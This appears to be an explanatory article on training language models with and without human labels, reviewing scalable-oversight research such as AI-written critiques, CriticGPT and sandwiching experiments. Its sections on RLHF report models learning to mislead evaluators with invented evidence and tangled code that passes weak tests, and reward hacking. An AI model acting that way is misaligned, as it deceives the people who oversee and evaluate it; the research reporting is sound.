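# Improving language models without labels: the limits of human labels, reward models and hand-built feedback for continual learning

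## How language models are trained on labels, rewards and checks, and why some want to do without them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Developers train it in two phases. During pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text, most of it from the internet, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. People don't have to label the text, because the next token serves as the label. During post-training, developers train the model to respond to requests and solve hard problems. For this they have relied mostly on signals that people supply: example answers, judgements of which answer is better, and automatic checks written for a particular kind of task. Many researchers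 expect those signals to run short as models improve, and are looking for ways to train without them.

Pretraining takes most of the computation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, repeats the computer scientist Yann LeCun's 2016 comparison, in which learning without labels is the bulk of the cake, learning from labels is the icing, and reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) is the cherry. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning has since become essential to training the leading models, so the source of the reward matters more than it did in 2016.

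A pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and an internet gambling law. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text such as web pages, which is a different task from answering questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the pretraining objective "misaligned" for this reason in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which set out the recipe that most later post-training developed from.

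### Three signals that people supply

The simplest signal is a labelled example, a prompt with a good answer attached. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model with the same next-token method, now on these answers. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts, as the first step towards InstructGPT. Each answer has to come from a person or model able to write it. Lambert reports that the output of stronger models has largely displaced human writing at this stage. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the research institute Ai2, starts from about a million examples that are mostly synthetic.

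Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and reward models exploit this. The OpenAI contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The team then trained a reward model, a language model whose final layer produces a single score instead of text. For each pair, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

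Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response that the person preferred, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The reward model, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ the score $r_\theta(x, y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two scores into an estimated probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. If the scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, because the formula uses only differences, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

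Noise in the judgements carries over into the scores. In the InstructGPT project, pairs of contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on, and 70% of those made by other contractors. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of one particular group of people.

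Developers next train the language model to score well. The model in training is called the policy, and it is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

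The outer $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from a collection $\mathcal{D}$. The first term inside is the expected reward, which is the average score $r(x,y)$ of responses sampled from the policy. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely give.

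The best possible policy for this objective has a known form, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use in their analysis of label-free rewards:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. The penalty matters because the reward is only an estimate of what people want, and maximising it without restraint can lead to overoptimisation, in which the policy produces high-scoring responses that people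 dislike.

The third signal is an automatic check, and training on its results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs whose correct outputs are known. In training, the model generates several answers to each question, its weights are adjusted to make the answers that passed more likely, and the process repeats, sometimes for hundreds of passes over the same questions. Lambert was on the team that coined the name and recalls that it was nearly "RL with ground truth rewards". Ground truth is a correct answer established independently of the model, so that name would have been too narrow, because a set of tests can accept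 many different programs that nobody wrote down in advance.

OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were the first to deploy this training successfully, and the rest of the industry followed. The objective is the same as before, with the check replacing $r$, though many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty because these rewards are less prone to overoptimisation. If the sampled answers to a question are all right or all wrong, comparing them provides no information, so many teams keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. As the model improves, it solves more of these problems over 80% of the time, and developers have to find harder ones.

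### What the signals cost for a sum, a summary and a side effect

Three tasks show how much the availability of labels, rewards and checks varies. The first is addition. A computer can generate any number of sums with their answers, and can check a response with one comparison. All three signals are available, and the check takes the least work and is the most accurate. Harder mathematics takes more work because people usually write the problems and reference answers, but checking each response against those answers still takes almost none.

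The second is a summary of a long report. Many different summaries would be good, so there is no single correct answer to compare with, and developers use human preferences instead. A rater has to read the report to know whether a summary left out something important. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) puts the reading time for a 5,000-word story at 15 to 30 minutes. At that pace, a 50,000-word report takes two and a half to five hours. The InstructGPT reward model used comparisons for 33,000 prompts. If every prompt had asked for a summary of such a report, the reading alone would have occupied all 40 contractors full time for one to two years. Raters who skim cost less, but they can judge mostly surface features. Lambert lists biases already familiar from ordinary preference data, including a preference for long responses,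 certain formatting and flattery, and a tendency to give too much weight to how a response begins.

The third task is to predict the side effects of a new drug. The question has a definite answer, but trials and years of ordinary use are needed to reveal it, and a rare effect may appear only after a great many patients have taken the drug. Medical records can provide labelled examples for older drugs. For the new one, a pharmacologist could say which of two predictions sounds more plausible, but a reward model trained on such opinions would score plausibility rather than accuracy. No program can check the prediction when the model makes it.

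Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000 for human preference data as small. The data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers can expect to throw out more of the early batches than the late ones. Specialists are scarce enough that buyers of mathematics and coding data have to book weeks ahead. According to *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026), labelling the individual reasoning steps in one mathematics corpus took about 800,000 human judgements, and one open collection of instructions drew on more than 13,000 volunteers.

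### Too expensive, or beyond anyone's judgement

The summary and the drug lack ground truth for different reasons. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes "scalable oversight" as the problem of training a system when a thorough evaluation takes too long to repeat often. In its example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot wants a result that would please the user after a few hours of detailed inspection. Someone could do that inspection once, but not for every training episode. The designer therefore uses quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and the robot can pass both by hiding the mess under the rug.

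Amodei and colleagues suggested showing the robot its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes, perhaps one in ten, while still judging it on all of them. To do well, the robot would have to learn which easily measured signals predict the thorough inspection that determines its true reward, and when they stop predicting it. This method depends on occasional reliable inspections, which a developer can use to tune the substitute signals and check whether training went wrong.

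Bowman and colleagues stress a harder case, in which the system may outperform its supervisors at most of the skills the task needs. In their example, people with no medical training must get only sound medical advice from a language model that has absorbed more medical research than any single clinician, along with many outdated and debunked claims. More time or money would not enable these people to tell which answers are sound. Researchers can study this case today because experts can still judge the answers. In the "sandwiching" design that Bowman and colleagues adopted, non-experts supervise the model and experts grade the result only at the end. Experts could not do this grading for a system better than the best of them.

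Later writers use one term for both problems. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as two sources of the oversight problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes the 2016 and 2022 definitions together, and adds that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using these oversight protocols in production. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that even if people with AI assistance could judge any single action of a very powerful model, judging every action would cost too much. Developers would leave most of the work to cheaper AI judges, which are less accurate than careful oversight and typically weaker than the model they monitor.

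The drug example fits partly into both cases. At the time of the prediction, no one can supply the label. An expensive trial can supply it some years later, but by then the developer will have trained several newer models.

### The argument against relying on supplied signals

The case for looking elsewhere rests on five premises, which different authors combine in different ways:

1. Expert labels cost too much to grow in step with training.
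2. Evaluators miss errors in work at or above their own level.
3. A learned reward stops tracking quality when a policy optimises it hard.
4. Hand-built checks cover only some tasks.
5. A model that keeps learning meets new tasks before anyone has labelled them.

He and colleagues base their argument on the first two premises, and call the result a supervision bottleneck. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey of how a model could keep improving once it is as capable as the people who supervise it. The cases that follow test each premise.

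The first premise is weaker than it sounds if it refers to labels in general. InstructGPT needed only tens of thousands of labelled prompts, and people preferred the output of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Models can also label data for one another at a fraction of the price of human labels. Sick and colleagues reply that each successive training method has left external supervision "relocated rather than removed". Fine-tuning needs reference solutions, RLVR needs correct final answers, and learning from another model needs a stronger model, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have. Lambert's description of current practice fits a narrower version of the premise, that labels only a few specialists can provide are becoming scarce. Lambert reports that synthetic data dominates where models are more reliable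 than people, but human work remains essential at the frontier of ability and for establishing what is true, and the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Premises 2 and 3 concern quality, which a larger budget would not obviously improve. The problems they describe can also compound each other. If raters overlook an error, as they often did in the critique experiments of Saunders and colleagues, the reward model does not learn from their labels to penalise it, and optimisation can then make the error more common.

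Some older evidence for premise 4 comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who sorted the requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. Classification and question answering, which automatic metrics handle best, made up about 18% of requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Those customers were using early models, and coding has since become a major use, which shifts the balance towards tasks that a program can check. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on how quickly people can build new checks.

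Premise 5 is the least tested. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a loop that runs without ongoing human annotation and in which each round builds on the results of the last. Such a system would, by design, keep training on tasks that no annotator has labelled. Whether it would meet many tasks that earlier labels had not prepared it for has to be tested.

Even if all five premises hold, they show only that the supplied signals run short. It does not follow that anything else works better.

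### Training without labels

Label-free training means training on a signal computed without ground truth or human judgements for the examples used, although the same model may have learned from millions of human labels at an earlier stage. The term is narrower than "self-improvement" as Yang and colleagues use it, because their automated loop may include a reward model that people's judgements helped to build. Label-free training concerns the signal that updates a model's weights, whereas the "recursive self-improvement" in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) refers to AI systems doing the research that produces their successors, with or without labels.

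He and colleagues sort the possible rewards by where they come from. An intrinsic reward depends only on the model's own outputs or probabilities. One kind uses agreement. If the model answers the same sum sixteen times and gives 77 eleven times, 77 becomes a pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct. Those eleven responses get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. Another kind uses confidence, and is higher when the model spreads its probability over fewer possible next tokens. Both kinds assume that answers with more agreement or confidence are more likely to be correct. When they aren't, training strengthens the mistake and can cause collapse, in which accuracy falls while the reward stays high.

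An external reward depends on something outside the model. Ordinary text can provide one if the model reasons about a passage and earns a reward for predicting how it continues, so every document becomes a source of answers. Other external rewards use problems that are harder to solve than to check. For example, finding the integral of a function can be hard, but a program can test a proposed answer by evaluating it numerically at a few points.

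Hand-built checks and external rewards often use the same tools, and He and colleagues count compilers and proof checkers among the external sources. They differ in what people must provide for each example. In ordinary RLVR, people supply each problem and its answer or tests. In the label-free version, they supply the checking procedure once, and the problems can come from raw text or from the model itself. Label-free training therefore still requires human work. Sick and colleagues go further than most by starting with only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra", and having the model write its own questions and answers. Their method raised the score of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, by 10.2 points on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions.

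He and colleagues expect external rewards to go further in the long run. An intrinsic reward can draw only on what the model has already learned, whereas a compiler checks a strong model's program as reliably as a weak one's. This is a good argument wherever a compiler or similar check applies. Both kinds of reward are easy to compute for the sum. A majority vote doesn't work for the summary, because no two summaries match word for word. An external reward is conceivable, since a method called DuPO scores an output by how well the model can reconstruct the original input from it. Applied to summaries, DuPO would favour the ones that keep the most detail, which is only part of what a reader wants. For the new drug, sixteen predictions may well agree, but there is no external reward until patients take it.

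## Human evaluators who miss flaws: the critique experiments of Saunders et al.

Researchers need answers with known errors to test whether evaluators miss them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) paid people to write summaries that each contained a serious flaw readers would struggle to spot. Other people then looked for the flaws, with as much time as they wanted, and found 27% of them.

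### Why a critique might be easier to check than an answer

More data will average out raters' random mistakes, but it won't help if they overlook the same kind of flaw every time. A policy can then learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed.

To help evaluators notice flaws, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested an assistant that writes critiques, short comments that each point out one flaw. This approach assumes that people can check a critique more easily than they can find the flaw themselves. The assumption is most plausible in 3-SAT, one of the team's test tasks, which involves choosing true or false for each of several variables so that every condition in a list holds. A critique identifies one condition that the answer breaks, so the reader has to check only that one.

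Critiques might even help where nobody could have supplied a correct label. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that no one has discovered. Raters would mark code containing it as safe, and a model trained on their labels would learn to do the same. But if an assistant pointed to the vulnerability, a programmer might be able to confirm it. Critiques help less with predicting the side effects of a new drug, because even a good objection to a prediction doesn't replace a clinical trial.

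### What the assistant added

The main task was topic-based summarisation, in which a summary covers one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Labellers wrote over 6,000 questions about such aspects, with summaries as answers, for more than 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The team then fine-tuned a single model to do five things: write a summary, judge whether a summary has any flaw, write a critique, judge whether a critique is valid and helpful, and revise a summary. In one example, the summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story was set in a video game. Training required extensive human work, including about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of critiques.

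In the assistance experiment, labellers wrote as many critiques as they could of the model's summaries, honest summaries by people, and the deliberately misleading ones. Half of the labellers worked alone. The others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws. Unassisted labellers criticised 54% of the model's summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average, while assisted labellers criticised 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Most of the extra critiques were of minor flaws, often omissions, but assisted labellers also found more major and critical flaws.

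Assisted labellers might have accepted bad critiques, so the team asked the writers of the misleading summaries whether each labeller had found the intended flaw. Assistance raised the rate from 27% to 45%, with a standard error of 5 points on each figure. The paper describes this as 50% more often, though the increase is closer to two thirds. The same writers considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the additional critiques were about as sound as the rest.

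These results support the premise that evaluators miss errors, even under easy conditions. OpenAI's overview of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), notes that people understand this task well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Even with eight critiques, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. But the writers had designed those flaws to escape notice, so the figures don't show how often people miss a model's accidental errors.

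### Flaws that a model detects and does not describe

An assistant can only help with the flaws it describes. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model: generating an answer (G), discriminating between good and bad answers (D), and critiquing them (C). They put all three on one scale by measuring the quality of the answers that each ability would deliver:

- G is the average quality of a single answer.
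- For D, the model writes two answers and scores each for how likely it is to contain a flaw. D is the quality of the answer with the better score.
- For C, the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person rates how severe each critique is, counting an invalid critique as the least severe. C is the quality of the answer with the milder critique.

The gaps between them are differences:

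$$\text{GD gap} = D - G, \qquad \text{GC gap} = C - G, \qquad \text{CD gap} = D - C$$

Suppose a model gets 60% of sums right. If it answers the same sum twice, both answers are right 36% of the time, both are wrong 16% of the time, and only one is right 48% of the time. Choosing between the answers matters only in these mixed pairs. If choosing by the model's own scores gives the right answer in three quarters of the mixed pairs, D is 36 + 36 = 72%. If choosing by its critiques gives the right answer in two thirds of them, C is 36 + 32 = 68%. The GD gap is then 12 points, the GC gap 8 and the CD gap 4.

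Summaries are not simply right or wrong, so one of the team's measures was a win rate, the share of comparisons in which labellers preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one from the same model. G is 50% by definition. When the model chooses among $N$ summaries, D and C can be at most $1 - \frac{1}{2N}$, which is 75% for two. The 75% follows if the chosen summary is compared with a random pick from the same pair. Half the time it is compared with itself, which counts as half a win, and half the time with the rejected summary, which it always beats if the model chose perfectly. The total is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. A win rate of 60% is therefore 40% of the way from chance to perfect selection.

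The GD and GC gaps were positive on every task that the models could do at all, so both scores and critiques helped to select better answers. The CD gap was positive for summarisation and 3-SAT, but negative for addition and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school exams. For summarisation, the CD gap stayed roughly constant across model sizes.

The gap can be negative because C includes an outside check, which the model's own score lacks. On the artificial tasks, a program did the checking instead of a person. For example, a model that is unsure whether a sum is correct can propose that a particular digit should be 4, and if the program confirms this, the answer is certainly wrong.

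A positive gap means that the model's scores separate good answers from bad ones better than its critiques do, even after a person has discarded the invalid critiques. The same network produces both, so it must contain some information about which answers are poor that is missing from the critiques. Similarly, people can recognise a cat in a photograph at once but struggle to explain why it isn't a dog. When Saunders and colleagues showed people eight critiques of each summary instead of one, selection improved but still seemed to fall short of selection by the model's own scores.

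A developer therefore has two imperfect training signals. The scores use more of what the model has learned, but people can't inspect the reasons behind them. People can inspect the critiques, though these leave out some flaws. The scores may also be accurate partly for reasons unrelated to flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model could recognise a particular labeller's writing style and predict that this person's summaries tend to be worse.

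The lack of ground truth limits all the summarisation results, since the labellers who judged quality were the same kind of people whose errors the study had exposed. Labellers agreed about 75% of the time when comparing critiques, no more often than when comparing summaries, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption that critiques are easier to judge. Saunders and colleagues add that some problems may be hard to put into words, and that some questions have no simpler checking task. For example, a critique of a plan for climate change may raise an economic question that itself depends on the climate.

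### Convincing wrong answers after RLHF

Saunders and colleagues trained their models only to imitate human examples. RLHF instead rewards a model for responses people approve of, which could make flaws harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

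The team trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences collected by the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own. Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the answers, with three minutes and the passage for each one. Ten students with programming experience evaluated the code, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each program. The evaluators didn't know whether a response came from before or after RLHF.

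| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. They put in no less effort after RLHF than before, still using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

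The training set-up had serious problems, though. For the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward models never received the story. Training this way can teach a policy to give convincing answers but not correct ones. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, their policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

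They then supplied the full story to both models, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. With the new model but the old truncation, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so the missing text explains much of the difference. Their computing budget let them test only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, the software had truncated roughly a third of the problems.

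The original team replies in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argue that truncation is common in popular training software, and that a reward model without the passage imitates a rater who has no time to check a long article. The second argument is somewhat convincing, since the summary raters described earlier face the same time pressure, but it doesn't justify withholding the passage from the model that has to answer. The experiment shows that RLHF can produce persuasive errors when the reward carries almost no information about correctness, but not how often ordinary RLHF does so. Before RLHF, people with the passage and three minutes to read it approved more than 40% of the wrong answers. These earlier error rates are firmer evidence about evaluators because they don't depend on the flawed reinforcement learning.

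### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

OpenAI returned to critiques with a harder task, a stronger model and RLHF. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model trained to review code written by ChatGPT. For most of the training data, contractors first edited a bug into the code and described it, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew of at least one real error, they could see which critiques had found it. The summarisation study had mostly lacked this kind of ground truth. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

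The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weaker performance mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries. They think some people could beat the model, but these contractors came from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data.

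The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples, mostly without code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. Part of the difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The comparison therefore shows that CriticGPT can direct people to bad labels, but not that its critiques make a reviewer four times as likely to spot a problem in a given answer.

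CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs far more often than the human reviewers did. Longer critiques, which made more claims, were more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include a false one. The team could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques, scoring each with the reward model and adding a bonus for every passage of code the critique commented on. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft and deleted the claims they didn't believe produced fewer false claims than the model alone, and more complete reviews than people alone. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training, because they never trained a policy on the assisted labels. They warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce others, which would then appear consistently in the data.

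### Critiques of critiques

If people struggle to check a critique, a second critique could help them check the first. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, using 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions. At the first level, a participant read two other people's answers to a question, criticised them and gave a final answer. At the second level, a participant did the same with two first-level critiques, and at the third, with two second-level critiques.

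On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83%, 91% and 94% with first-, second- and third-level critiques. Much of this gain comes from pooling several people's work. A third-level critique takes about as much effort as seven direct answers, and majority votes using that much effort scored 86% with direct answers and 91% with second-level critiques. The test had only 64 questions, so the third level's remaining advantage over the second is about two questions.

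The participants then supervised a model on mathematics that was harder for them. On their own they answered 44% of the questions correctly, while Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B answered 63% correctly. Participants who read and criticised the model's answers reached 69%, so weaker supervisors could improve slightly on a stronger model. They reached 70% when they read the model's critiques of its own answers, but 66% with another level of critique. On an English test for language students, the third level gave the best results with the 72B model but not with a smaller one, so there is little sign that adding levels reliably helps.

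Models did worse when they did all the critiquing themselves. When Qwen2.5-14B compared one right answer with one wrong one, it reached the right answer only 56% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it recovered the right one about 1% of the time. These models are small by 2026 standards, but the result matters for any plan to supervise models without people, because a critic that mostly repeats its input adds no supervision.

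### Critiques in 2025 and 2026

In more recent experiments, a model receives the critique instead of a person. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from weaker models improved stronger models' answers on reasoning and alignment tasks more than drawing extra samples did. Low-quality critiques weakened the effect. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a case in which a reviewing model wrongly claimed that a correct count of 17 circles was too high, and the model under review changed its answer to 7. The weakest reviewer often restated the solution in polished language and declared it correct.

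Training can make critics better at both detecting and explaining errors. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics with two stages of reinforcement learning. In its worked example, a critic trained only on demonstrations missed an error. After the first stage it detected the error, and after the second it also made a suggestion that led to the right answer. This addresses the problem behind the CD gap, although one example is not enough to tell how far the gap has closed. The difficulty may also grow as models become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

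People can also follow a critique too closely. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gave four people the same AI-written critique of a research paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to prove much, but closer agreement among people who have all read the same critique is not good evidence that they are right.

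The most established everyday use of critiques is in code review. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that a model trained to review code automatically checks every proposed change to the company's code, and that letting it search the whole codebase and run programs helps it find more real bugs with fewer false alarms. If AI-assisted code review counts as scalable oversight, this qualifies the statement in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that no frontier laboratory is known to use scalable oversight in production. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025), one of CriticGPT's developers, adds that more than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews were positive. That figure measures whether developers liked the comments, not how many bugs both they and the reviewer missed. The reviewer and the code generator are the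 same model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz warns that developers may come to rely too heavily on the reviewer, and that models may learn to write code that passes its checks without being correct.

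## Non-experts supervising a stronger model: the experiment of Bowman et al.

The critique experiments gave evaluators one kind of help, a list of possible flaws. Supervisors could also question a model freely, ask it for evidence, and check whether it gives the same answer when asked twice. Testing whether this makes them reliable requires a model that knows more than its supervisors, and someone else who can tell which answers are right. Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, set up such a test in 2022, even though no model yet broadly exceeded people's abilities. Participants who questioned a chatbot answered about 10 percentage points more questions correctly than the chatbot did alone.

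### How sandwiching works

Ajeya Cotra proposed the sandwiching design in 2021, suggesting that researchers choose weak supervisors instead of waiting for a stronger model. The name refers to the model's place between the non-experts who supervise it and the experts who grade the result. For example, people who barely know French could try to train a model to translate it, and bilingual people would judge the translations. The non-experts may use any method, but they may not get help from the experts or consult anything the experts have written.

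Bowman and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it does when asked. They call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning or a few good examples in the prompt, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned on that task if it is capable but performs poorly when simply asked. The non-experts try to close the gap between capability and performance, but they cannot tell how large it is.

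A full study has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying to get good work from the model until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then compare the result with the work of a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the oversight method and run the inner loop again. They stop when they can say whether any method of that type works and, if none does, how often such methods fail and how harmful the failures would be. The goal is a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, with no expert grading to correct them.

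The 2022 experiment simplified this design. Participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it, and the researchers used existing answer keys instead of experts.

### Questioning a chatbot about exams and short stories

The model was a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful. One task used exam questions from MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, not enough time to read the whole story, while the model had the full text. Every question in both tasks had four answer choices.

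Five people worked on each task, and the results include four of the five. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. They could type anything into the model's chat window and reset the conversation. They submitted each answer with one of five confidence levels.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
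| Four people alone, pooled | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The best prompting method had the model reason through each question 20 times and answer based on the reasoning that a reward model scored highest. For MMLU, the prompt also contained five solved examples. The expert figure for MMLU is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would score, and the expert figure for QuALITY comes from a team of readers with no time limit.

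On each task, one person working with the model closed about 40% of the gap between the model's accuracy with the best prompting and expert accuracy. Pooling the answers of people who used the model raised this to about 50% on MMLU and 70% on QuALITY. However, the pooled answers of four people without the model already matched the best prompting on MMLU, so on that task the model was stronger than a typical participant but not than the group.

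According to their notes, participants working on MMLU learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. To expose contradictions, they also asked about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between. They had only their own knowledge and the model's consistency to judge its answers by, whereas on QuALITY they could also check the model against the text by asking for quotations and searching the story for them.

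### Whether the answers would make good training labels

Bowman and colleagues did not train a model on the participants' answers, though they thought such answers could probably improve one. The averages support this view, since the pooled labels were 12 to 19 points more accurate than the model's best answers. But averages don't show whether the remaining errors are random or consistent.

The confident errors are the most serious problem. With the model's help, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Discarding doubtful labels, the usual remedy, would have helped little here. The pooled answer had maximum confidence for 84 of the MMLU questions, and 81% of those answers were correct, so about 16 of the group's 22 errors had maximum confidence. On QuALITY, about 11 of 14 did. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model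 made them sound plausible.

The pooling method may have contributed. It multiplied the probabilities that the four people gave to each choice, so one person who was certain could outvote three who were each 60% confident in another answer.

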